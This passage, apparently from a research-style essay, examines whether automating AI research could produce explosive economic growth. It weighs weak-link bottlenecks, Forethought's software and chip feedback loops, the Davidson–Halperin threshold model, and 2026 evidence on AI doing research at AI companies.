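Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Software accounts for about 2 percent of the American economy, so on their formula infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1 percent. They put the cognitive work that people could do remotely at a third of the economy, and making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by 18 percent. These figures assume that people don't move to other jobs. If all the freed labour worked as well in the remaining tasks as the labour already there, automating cognitive work would raise output by about 78 percent. Office workers can't become electricians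 overnight, so the short-run gain would be nearer 18 percent.

The choice of σ matters even more, and σ can change over time. A laboratory that must follow an existing test procedure has a σ near zero. Given a few years and very cheap analysis, it can redesign the procedure to require fewer tests.

### Past automation as a guide

Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in several American industries and estimate when machines took over each one. On these estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines also got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its later productivity growth, even if machines had improved just as much.

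The economists describe their measurement as "heroic". If businesses automated tasks at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, their estimate of the advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

They then simulated a future in which automation also speeds up the search for new ideas. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be at today's growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. That simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual long-run rate, so it is a better guide to how long the acceleration takes than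 to when it will happen.

### When automation keeps going

The laboratory example covers only one round of automation. If AI and robots later take over half the technicians' work, and the displaced technicians all move to the other half, output again rises about 2.7 times at σ = 0.3. After three such rounds, it is nearly 20 times its original level. A bottleneck limits output in each round, but output keeps growing as long as the bottleneck keeps shrinking.

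Davidson and three economists rely on this when they answer the weak-link argument. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, found that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough. (In one of their simulations, AI research leads to a singularity within six years.)

Jones and Tonetti's own equations show what "fast enough" means. When the division of income between labour and the owners of machines is stable,

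growth in output per person = growth in people's own productivity + x / (1 − σ)

where x is the yearly percentage rate at which the share of tasks left to people shrinks. If that share halves at regular intervals, output grows at a constant rate. Explosive growth requires the halvings to come closer and closer together.

In Jones and Tonetti's private business case, the human share of tasks initially falls by 1.7 percent a year, a rate that halves it about every 41 years. In their computer case, it initially falls by 4 percent a year, which halves it about every 17 years. With σ at 0.3 and people improving by half a percent a year, output per person would double in four years if the human share halved about every six years. For it to double every year, the share would have to halve every 17 months.

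If there is a task that machines can never do, this process eventually stops. Once people have only that task left, x falls to zero, and output per person can grow only as fast as people get better at the task. Jones and Tonetti suggest examples such as running a kindergarten classroom or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

"Eventually" could still be a long way off. If tasks that account for 5 percent of current costs can never be automated and everything else becomes free, output rises 3.6 times if nobody changes jobs. It rises about 72 times if all the freed labour moves to the remaining tasks, which is as much growth as two centuries at 2 percent a year. The human tasks might also lie outside the industries that make AI. A shortage of kindergarten teachers, for example, would hold down measured output without stopping chip production. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long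 Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks AI that could maintain and expand itself without people is almost imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it may never exist.

The weak-link economists and their critics can accept the same equations but disagree about how quickly automation will happen. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with about 10 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fast case, mainly because it predicts earlier automation.

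### Evidence against the view

AI has improved at software work faster than many forecasters expected. The evaluation group METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post from early 2026, describes a forecaster's prediction that this length would be 24 hours at the end of that year. Within a month of the prediction, a new model had an estimated length of about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the length doubled roughly every three and a half months in 2025. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, after a period of doubt in 2025, many experts began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion.

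These results weaken Erdil's premise that AI research would not be much easier to automate than remote work in general. They weaken the argument about real-world data less, because the largest successes came on software that is easy and inexpensive to check. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* explains that a computer can easily grade code against a good set of tests, but that it is much harder for it to judge whether an agent has understood a customer who doesn't know exactly what to ask for.

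Strong progress on work of that kind, without years of practice in the jobs concerned, would be direct evidence against Reed's view. A steep rise in revenue per chip would undermine Erdil's claim that AI needs about as much computing power as the workers it replaces. A tenfold acceleration in algorithms on a nearly fixed stock of chips would refute Erdil's main objection to the software loop. If one developer pulled years ahead of its rivals while using few of their ideas, Hanson's view that progress is widely shared would look wrong.

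The weak-link argument would be doubtful if the human share of tasks began to halve every few years in physical industries as well as in offices. Economic statistics would probably show this late, since they average over the whole economy. Chip factories could show it sooner, if engineers brought a new manufacturing process to a high yield with a small fraction of the test wafers that the previous process needed.

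## The view that growth starts slowly and then becomes explosive

Weak links and long building times can keep growth slow for years without limiting it permanently. In Forethought's March 2025 paper on the feedback loops, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill say that both chip loops are more likely than the software loop to keep accelerating. They also expect the chip loops to start later and each pass to take longer. If they are right, AI could have moderate effects for years and then transform the economy very quickly.

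### Why the chip loops start late

Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, then chip research, and chip production last. AI developers can watch their own engineers at work and produce the training data they need on their own computers. Chip research involves a wider variety of tasks, at companies that mostly don't develop AI. Chip production adds physical work, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to advance.

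The same order also puts the options with the shortest delays first, which is partly why *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concentrates on software. A developer in a hurry would start with software, move on to chip designs that existing fabs can make, and turn to new machines and buildings only when the quicker gains ran short.

The chip loops may also begin with a smaller jump. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), a rough research note, compares the pace of progress just before and just after automation. It estimates that progress would become 2 to 20 times as fast in software and 2 to 14 times as fast in chip design, though the top figure for chip design assumes that AI finds a perfect processor design within two years. Chip production would probably speed up least at first. By then developers might have increased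 their computing power quickly by moving chips from other uses to AI training, and once they had moved them all, further growth would need new fabs.

Forethought thinks the change from human to AI research could take anything from months to decades. In the note, the change begins when adding 1 percent more AI workers speeds up progress a tenth as much as adding 1 percent more people, and ends when it speeds up progress nine tenths as much.

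### The odds that each loop accelerates

Continued acceleration, as opposed to a jump in the pace of progress, requires returns to research (r) above 1. Forethought gives rough odds that each loop will meet this condition, both alone and combined with the loops that start before it.

| Loop | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Chance that it accelerates with the earlier loops |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | – |
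| Chip research | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | 80% | 90% |

For software, Forethought's central estimate of r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so the evidence supports only about an even chance that r exceeds 1. For chips, the historical record suggests that computing power per dollar doubled about five times for each doubling of research. Forethought expects a lower figure from now on, because AI would at first supply only the thinking and because chips are getting closer to physical limits, but it still thinks r will probably exceed 1.

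The argument about chip production relies less on history. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and fabs, which puts r at 1. If the robots also improve their own design, r rises above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower r, although Forethought points out that innovation has more than made up for such scarcity in the past.

These percentages are judgements, and the combined ones reflect how Forethought thinks the loops are related. If the software and chip research loops were independent, the chance that at least one accelerated would be 82.5 percent, and adding chip production would raise it to 96.5 percent. Forethought's lower figures of 75 and 90 percent make sense if one mistake could affect the estimates for several loops, for instance if AI researchers run out of good ideas sooner than human researchers did. All the percentages leave out regulation and war, and they don't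 cover when any acceleration would happen.

### How far each loop could go

An accelerating loop may still hit a physical limit before it has changed much. Forethought estimates that better software could multiply effective compute by about 10^12 before reaching such a limit (10^13 in the paper's summary). Better chip technology could multiply it by another 10^6, and making more chips by another 10^5. Capturing all of the sun's energy from space would multiply it by a further 10^9.

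In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced an improvement about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. Software therefore has room for about four more such improvements, chip technology for two, and chip production for nearly two without going into space. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, slightly slower than it has recently, software progress would reach its limit after 12 years, and chip technology and chip production would allow another 11 years of growth. Almost half of those 23 years of growth would therefore still be possible if software progress ended early.

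Forethought also finds it conceivable that effective compute would double every day or so in the last stages. It cites fruit flies as an example from nature, since a single pair can produce about 200 adults in eight days, each with a new brain. This shows that physics allows small brains to be copied very quickly. It is weak evidence about fabs, because a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software and nobody knows how to grow a processor in a week.

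### Gradual, bumpy and rapid scenarios

In Forethought's gradual scenario, progress builds slowly as AI improves chips and industry expands, and only later becomes extremely fast. In its bumpy scenario, software takes off first but levels off after a limited gain, and progress picks up again when the chip loops strengthen. Both involve long delays and a large industrial expansion before AI becomes far more capable than people. Forethought remarks that strategists have given these scenarios relatively little thought.

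In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI then shortens delays in chip research and production so much that the chip loops start at high speed, before software progress has noticeably slowed.

The scenarios differ mainly in how much AI can shorten physical delays before it has many more chips. Forethought argues that AI will speed up the quick parts of each loop first and then use what it has gained to shorten the slow ones, so the slowest part need not set the pace. It adds that some of the slowest parts, such as basic materials science, contribute only a little to progress. This argument works fairly well for chip research, where a new design can raise performance without any new physics, but less well for chip production, since a fab that lacks one essential machine cannot make advanced chips.

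The route also affects who would have power over AI. A software explosion would run on existing chips, so the company with the most chips and the best algorithms, most likely an American one, could pull far ahead. If progress depended on better chips, suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have indirect influence over it. If it depended on far more chips, mining, construction and energy companies would have influence too. Forethought expects China and the Gulf states to play a larger part in that case because they can expand industry quickly, and suggests that authoritarian countries might benefit from higher rates of saving.

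Forethought concludes that the slower routes would spread power more widely. That is likely true across countries, but less clear across companies. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and TSMC makes most advanced chips, so either company could hold up everyone else in a takeoff that depended on better chips.

### A model that joins the loops

Forethought's odds say little about how AI research and the rest of the economy would affect each other. Davidson worked on this with the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. Their 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, puts the software, chip research and economic loops into one set of equations. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, the AI workforce is in effect the world's effective compute. AI does some share of the tasks in each of four activities, and people do the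 rest:

- final output, the goods and services the economy produces
- software research, which makes AI more efficient
- hardware research, which gets more computing power from each dollar spent on chips
- general research, which improves technology in the rest of the economy

The economy spends a fixed part of its output on chips. More output therefore buys more AI workers, who produce more output and do more research. Growth becomes explosive if

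fY + fS·rS + fH·rH + fA·rA / (1 − α) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does in final output (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) or general research (A), and each r is the returns to research in that field. α is the share of income that goes to the owners of machines and other capital, so 1 − α is labour's share.

The condition comes from adding up the further gains that a 1 percent increase in effective compute eventually produces. In software research, 1 percent more AI labour raises total research effort by fS percent, which improves software by fS·rS percent. Hardware research likewise adds fH·rH percent.

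The extra AI labour raises the work done in producing final output by fY percent. The economy adds ordinary machines in proportion, so output and spending on chips also rise by fY percent. General research improves technology by fA·rA percent. This raises output, which pays for more machines, which raise output again. Dividing fA·rA by labour's share gives the total rise in output from all these rounds.

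Growth keeps accelerating if the four amounts add up to more than 1 percent, because each round is then larger than the last. If the total is below 1 percent, the rounds get smaller and the effect fades.

### How much automation is enough

Davidson and colleagues set rS at 1, rH at 5, rA at 0.32 and labour's share at 0.6. The value of rH comes from the history of Moore's law under human researchers. Since 0.32 / 0.6 is about 0.53, the condition becomes

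fY + fS + 5·fH + 0.53·fA > 1

If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, the left-hand side is 7.53 times that share, and growth explodes once the share passes about 13 percent. If AI does tasks only in hardware research, the threshold is 20 percent.

| Where AI does tasks | Share needed in each |
|---|---|
| Software research only | 100%, and then only borderline |
| Software research and final output | 50% |
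| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Software research, hardware research and final output | 14% |
| All four | 13% |

Automating one task in hardware research counts the same as automating five in software research or final output. A later column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues), gives a ratio of about ten between hardware research and final output, but the equations support five. A ratio of nearly ten applies to general research.

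The model also explains why growth might respond weakly to automation at first. With 5 percent of tasks automated everywhere, an initial gain of 1 percent in effective compute leads to a further gain of 0.38 percent, then 0.14 percent and so on, for a total of 1.6 percent. With 10 percent automated, the total is about 4 percent. With 13 percent automated, it is about 48 percent, and just above that level of automation, it has no limit. Davidson and colleagues calculate that the economy's long-run growth rate would double at about 8 percent automation, which is well over half the level needed for explosive growth.

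The value of rS matters much less when automation is equal everywhere than when only software research is automated. An earlier draft of *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses software evidence from chess programs and computer vision, where estimates of rS range from 0.83 to 1.3. At 0.83, even complete automation of software research would never cause an explosion by itself, while at 1.3, automating 77 percent of it would. Across the same range, the threshold for equal automation everywhere stays between 12.8 and 13.6 percent.

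Hardware matters far more. If rH were 2.5 instead of 5, the threshold for equal automation would rise from 13 to 20 percent, and the threshold for hardware research alone would rise to 40 percent. If rH were 1, the threshold for equal automation would be 28 percent. These shares are still modest, so a lower rH weakens the result but does not overturn it.

### From a threshold to a date

Growth can still take years to take off once the threshold is crossed. In simulations by Davidson and colleagues, the singularity comes after about six years if AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks elsewhere. If AI instead does the same share of tasks in every activity, the singularity comes after about nine years at 20 percent and about 16 years at 15 percent.

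The date comes earlier in the six-year case than in the nine-year case, even though the left-hand side of the condition is lower (1.33 compared with 1.51). This is because the condition measures the size of the return from each round, while the date also depends on how quickly that return arrives. Software was already improving quickly before automation, which probably explains why fully automating software research brings the date forward so much.

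Growth that later becomes explosive can start slowly. Suppose, as a simplification, that growth starts at 3 percent a year, that a singularity lies 16 years ahead, and that the growth rate doubles every time the remaining time halves. Growth then reaches 6 percent after eight years, 12 percent after 12 years and 24 percent after 14. After those first eight years, output is only about 10 percent higher than it would have been with steady growth of 3 percent, so economists could easily mistake this period for ordinary strong growth.

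The same curve narrowly fails Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, because the first one-year doubling of output begins about 16 months before the singularity, roughly a month before the first four-year doubling is complete. A curve with the same starting growth rate would pass if the singularity were 17 or more years away. Views that use the same equations for explosive growth can therefore fall on either side of the usual line between fast and slow takeoffs.

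Close to the threshold, the wait could be much longer. Davidson and colleagues write in their column that it "may take many decades" for output to diverge. Li and colleagues found a related difficulty in their model of software research. Suppose forecasters know that growth will eventually explode, but think the feedback might be only barely strong enough. For long waits, doubling the wait then only halves the probability that growth has not yet exploded. The average wait is infinite, even though an explosion is certain. A single-date forecast for an economy near the threshold is therefore of little use.

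### Fabs that take no time to build

In the model, money spent on chips produces working chips without anyone having to build a fab first, and the supply of machines that fabs need is unlimited. If the world's chip budget doubled tomorrow, the amount of new computing power in the model would double too. In reality, chipmakers would have to wait for EUV machines, and much of the money would push up prices.

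Ord's condition on generation time applies here too. On the 16-year curve, growth is 16 percent with three years left. To stay on the curve after that, the economy would have to fit unlimited rounds of investment into about the time it now takes to build one fab. The curve is believable beyond that point only if AI has already found much faster ways to build fabs. Delays would also slow growth in the earlier years, so the simulated dates are probably too early for any path that depends on many new chips.

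The simulation also starts from unrealistic investment rates. These affect the dates but not the 13 percent threshold, because the condition does not include the share of output that the economy invests. The threshold is therefore more reliable than the dates.

Another delay could arise inside research itself. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, objects to the standard assumption that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. He gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test each improvement before the next one could build on it.

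More researchers could work at the same time if they had better tools for dividing up the work, such as an accurate simulator of the production line. If those tools improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the standard result holds. If the tools improve more slowly, an explosion takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

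Nobody has good measurements of the point at which extra AI agents mostly repeat one another's work. Trammell proposes looking for it by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem and a fixed period to work on it. That would be fairly cheap for software. A similar test in chip manufacturing would require wafers and machine time, unless a simulator could replace both.

### AI that replaces labour smoothly

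The low thresholds depend above all on the assumption that AI can replace labour smoothly, which in the terms of the weak-link argument means an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 1. Growth can then become explosive while people still do 87 percent of the tasks. If the elasticity is below 1, automating a fixed 13 percent of tasks gives only a limited gain.

Past automation provides a test of this assumption. With an elasticity of 1, each task keeps the same share of total costs no matter how cheap it becomes, so the share of income paid for machines would rise permanently as they took over more tasks. On Jones and Tonetti's rough estimates of past automation, labour's share of income in American private business should have fallen from 67 percent in 1950 to 19 percent in 2023, if all tasks had equal weight. Davidson and colleagues use 60 percent for today's share. New kinds of work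 may explain part of the gap, but the simplest explanation is that automated tasks became cheap and the remaining human tasks made up a larger share of total costs, as the weak-link economists would expect.

Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks are important and rely on fast automation of new tasks to overcome them. Passing 13 percent would then no longer signal an approaching explosion, because the human share of tasks would also have to keep shrinking at an increasing rate.

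In the earlier draft, Davidson and colleagues warn that in chip research, for example, AI might excel at architecture and testing while people still had to carry out the physical experiments. With an elasticity of 1, AI could make up for a shortage of experimenters by doing more design work, but in a real laboratory the extra designs would soon lengthen the queue for experiments.

Davidson and colleagues also warn that rH may not stay at 5 as transistors approach their physical limits, so they suggest that the threshold marks the start of a temporary period of accelerating growth. The gains in that period could still be large. Forethought estimates a further millionfold gain from chip technology, or about 20 doublings. If rH stayed at 5, the industry would reach that limit after doubling its cumulative research four times, to 16 times the present total, whereas it would need a million times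 the present total if rH averaged 1.

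## The view that software improves so fast that factories do not set the pace

Chip factories limit the pace of AI only if better AI needs more or better chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) suppose that AI becomes able to do all the work of AI research and that the stock of chips stops growing on the same day. They conclude that software alone could plausibly produce dramatically more advanced AI within months, long before a fab begun that day could open.

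### A large workforce on existing chips

Training a model takes far more calculation than running one copy of it, so once training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second.

The number of copies a developer can run rises as models grow. A developer with 100 times the training compute does best to train a model about ten times as large on about ten times as much data. Each copy then takes about ten times as much compute to run, so 100 times the compute can run about ten times as many copies. Eth and Davidson expected many millions of copies within a few years.

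The first AI able to do all of a researcher's work might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand experts. But Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency was already doubling about every six months. At that rate, the same chips would soon support a much larger workforce. They guess that the doubling time would then fall to a month or two.

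Progress would keep speeding up only if r, the returns to research, stayed above 1. Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r that ranged from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, with image recognition at 1.4. They settled on a higher range of about 1 to 4 for AI software as a whole, because most estimates leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training. They then halved this to 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had more chips to experiment with every year. They put the probability of an explosion on fixed chips at 30 to 60 percent, close to the even odds Forethought gives the software loop.

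Progress could be fast for a while even if r is below 1. With an r of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, software would double five or six times in the first year. That is about as much as AI has recently gained in a year from software and chips together.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites newer central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI research would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation.

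The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, also expects AI research to speed up sharply once AI takes it over. But its *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model did, largely because it predicts that AI will speed up research less before then. The date depends heavily on whether the length of task that AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing that assumption could move automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model has 8 adjustable quantities instead of 33 and predicts near-complete automation of AI research in about 2032.

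### What fast software would do to the chip loops

A tenfold gain in software efficiency raises effective compute as much as having ten times as many chips. Factories would therefore no longer determine when AI overtakes people, though they could still determine how far AI advances once software nears its limits.

The chip loops would also start with a very large supply of AI researchers, as in Forethought's rapid scenario. How much they could improve chips depends on their abilities. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise economic output in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They think the narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate soon, because a computer can quickly check work in programming or mathematics. If only the narrow abilities accelerated, AI would probably help much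 more with circuit design than with a new manufacturing process, which engineers have to test on wafers.

Even the narrow kind could stop early. If a piece of software already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, research can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of training than others, so they expect spurts of growth that end when the other parts become the bottleneck.

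### Fifteen percent and nine percent

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close AI is to accelerating by itself, with no growth in human staff or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Their calculation leaves out the slower loop through revenue and follows a gain of one point around the software loop:

1. The better AI raises research effort by some percentage, x.
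2. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been roughly tripling every year, so 1 percent more effort is assumed to bring 1 percent more efficiency. The algorithms therefore improve by x percent.
3. In Epoch AI's data, the index rises by about 6.5 points whenever compute is multiplied by 2.7 (the mathematical constant e). An extra 1 percent of efficiency therefore adds about 0.065 points, and x percent adds 0.065x.

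A one-point gain in a model's score leads to at least one further point if 0.065x is 1 or more, where x is the percentage by which the first point raises research productivity. That means x must be at least about 15. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching models had made its research about 15 percent more productive.

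The figure to compare with this is 9 percent per point, by a rough calculation. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI helped engineers. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9 percent per point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. At that rate, each point leads to a bit less than 0.6 of a further point, so one initial point produces a little over two points in total.

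Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain "very likely to be an overestimate". METR's own survey of technical workers gave a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would work out to only 4.4 percent per point. Both surveys covered people's productivity, which is only one part of research effort.

But the 9 percent is an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful to researchers. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those eight would have added 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

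The threshold is just as uncertain. It is based on algorithmic efficiency tripling every year, but Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of the largest models to tenfold a year for all software together. With research effort still tripling, their formula gives very different thresholds across this range.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per point |
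|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

At tenfold growth, even the 9 percent average would be enough. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The loop is therefore probably within a factor of two or three of the threshold, but the two percentages are too uncertain to show which side it is on.

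### Signs of acceleration in 2026

AI now does much of the work at the companies that develop it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports Anthropic figures showing that AI wrote over 80 percent of approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. Anthropic estimates that the share of research and development led by Claude, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

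Automating a quarter of the work can add much less than a quarter to progress. Suppose that this 26 percent also accounted for 26 percent of research costs, and that AI did it instantly and for free. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, the weak-link formula gives 14 percent more research if the people who did that work sit idle, and 54 percent more if they all move to the remaining tasks. The rise from almost nothing to a quarter in five months is more striking than the level itself.

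Estimates based on code output suggest a larger effect. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. The productivity gain is well below eightfold because people write more code when it becomes easier to write, and the extra code is worth less.

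OpenAI has published a more direct measure of its models' progress, called pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI tested 13 of its models on the same portion of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast.

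This steep fall could be the start of a software explosion, but there is a more ordinary explanation. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described the model that ended this period, in about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the steep fall comes from delayed human research and a stock of chips that had grown in the meantime. The fall would level off once OpenAI had caught up, whereas a feedback loop would keep it steep or make it steeper.

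Loss also does not show whether the gain came from software or from chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks more efficient use of compute is a very large part of the acceleration. Confirming this would require knowing how much compute was used to train each model.

Broader measures of ability have not shown the same break. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much use they make of longer outputs. Reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model further by rewarding good answers, can also improve it greatly with no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but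 capability scores of 127 and 149.

Reinforcement learning also explains an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused this, and the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The improvement of Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments on LessWrong, asks why this second acceleration should be credited to AI doing research when Anthropic could have adopted the same method later.

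The evidence from 2026 is therefore much stronger on how much research work AI does than on how much AI has sped up progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects a clearer effect soon. According to Lorica, he thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

### Experiments need chips

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI researchers need much of their computing power for experiments to find out what works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training of models it released, with the rest going into experiments and other training that never directly reached a product. A million AI systems doing research with a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

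It is hard to tell from past progress how much better software depends on having more chips, because the two improved together. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so the extra chips may have made many of the better algorithms possible.

Suppose algorithms become ten times as efficient while the stock of chips stays the same. If researchers can learn what they need from models of the same ability as before, each experiment needs a tenth of the computation and they can run ten times as many. Better software then removes the limit that the stock of chips puts on software research. But if a useful experiment must use a fixed fraction of the computation in the largest training run, and that run still takes all the chips for just as long, researchers can run no more experiments than before, even if there are a thousand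 times as many researchers.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied how AI companies responded to changes in the relative cost of researchers and experimental compute, to estimate how well each can replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that, on the limited data available, software progress alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody yet knows whether experiments have to grow that way.

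Some evidence suggests that algorithmic progress depends on the size of the model. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If part of each advance works only on a larger model, a developer with a fixed supply of chips would gain less and less from new algorithms. But Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have found algorithms that favor large models because they expected to have more chips. If they expected no new chips, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

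Eth and Davidson also reply that small experiments can reveal a lot about large models, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. They add that AI researchers could check every experiment for mistakes before it started, stop it as soon as the answer was clear and compare the result with all earlier ones. These researchers could also concentrate on work that takes little compute, such as giving a finished model better instructions and tools. These replies make it likely that thought can replace some experiments, but they don't show that it can keep doing so through ten or twenty doublings.

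METR's test on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible, is less encouraging for this view. People's labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI agents found their first improvements cheaply but gained almost nothing more after spending a few thousand dollars per run. The agents seem to have run out of easy improvements. Better agents may get further, and the result covers only one well-studied problem.

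Copies of one model may also produce ideas that are too similar. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, though he expects developers to make AI teams more varied eventually. His other objection is that many calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones to finish. Extra chips allow more runs at the same time, but shortening each run requires some further advance, such as faster chips.

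### The time needed to train a new model

Training runs for the largest models can take three months or more, which limits how quickly the software loop can repeat. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, for example, a developer could cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain to put toward a better model.

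If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 90 percent as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. At 75 percent, they fit into eight months. Both examples meet Ord's Zeno condition only because training time shrinks towards zero in them.

A minimum training time would rule out a singularity, but software could still improve very quickly. Suppose each training run takes 75 percent as long as the one before until runs reach two weeks, and stay there. The developer would reach that minimum after about six and a half months and could then train 26 generations a year. The software loop could repeat dozens of times before a new fab made its first chip. Training time therefore gives much less reason than experiments do to expect factories to set the pace.

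### What would settle the matter

Most of the necessary data is available only to AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, what share of technical advances comes from AI, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. With this data, economists could replace most of the guesses behind the 15 and 9 percent figures.

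The best test of the objection about experiments would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive with human researchers and suggest using AI researchers instead.

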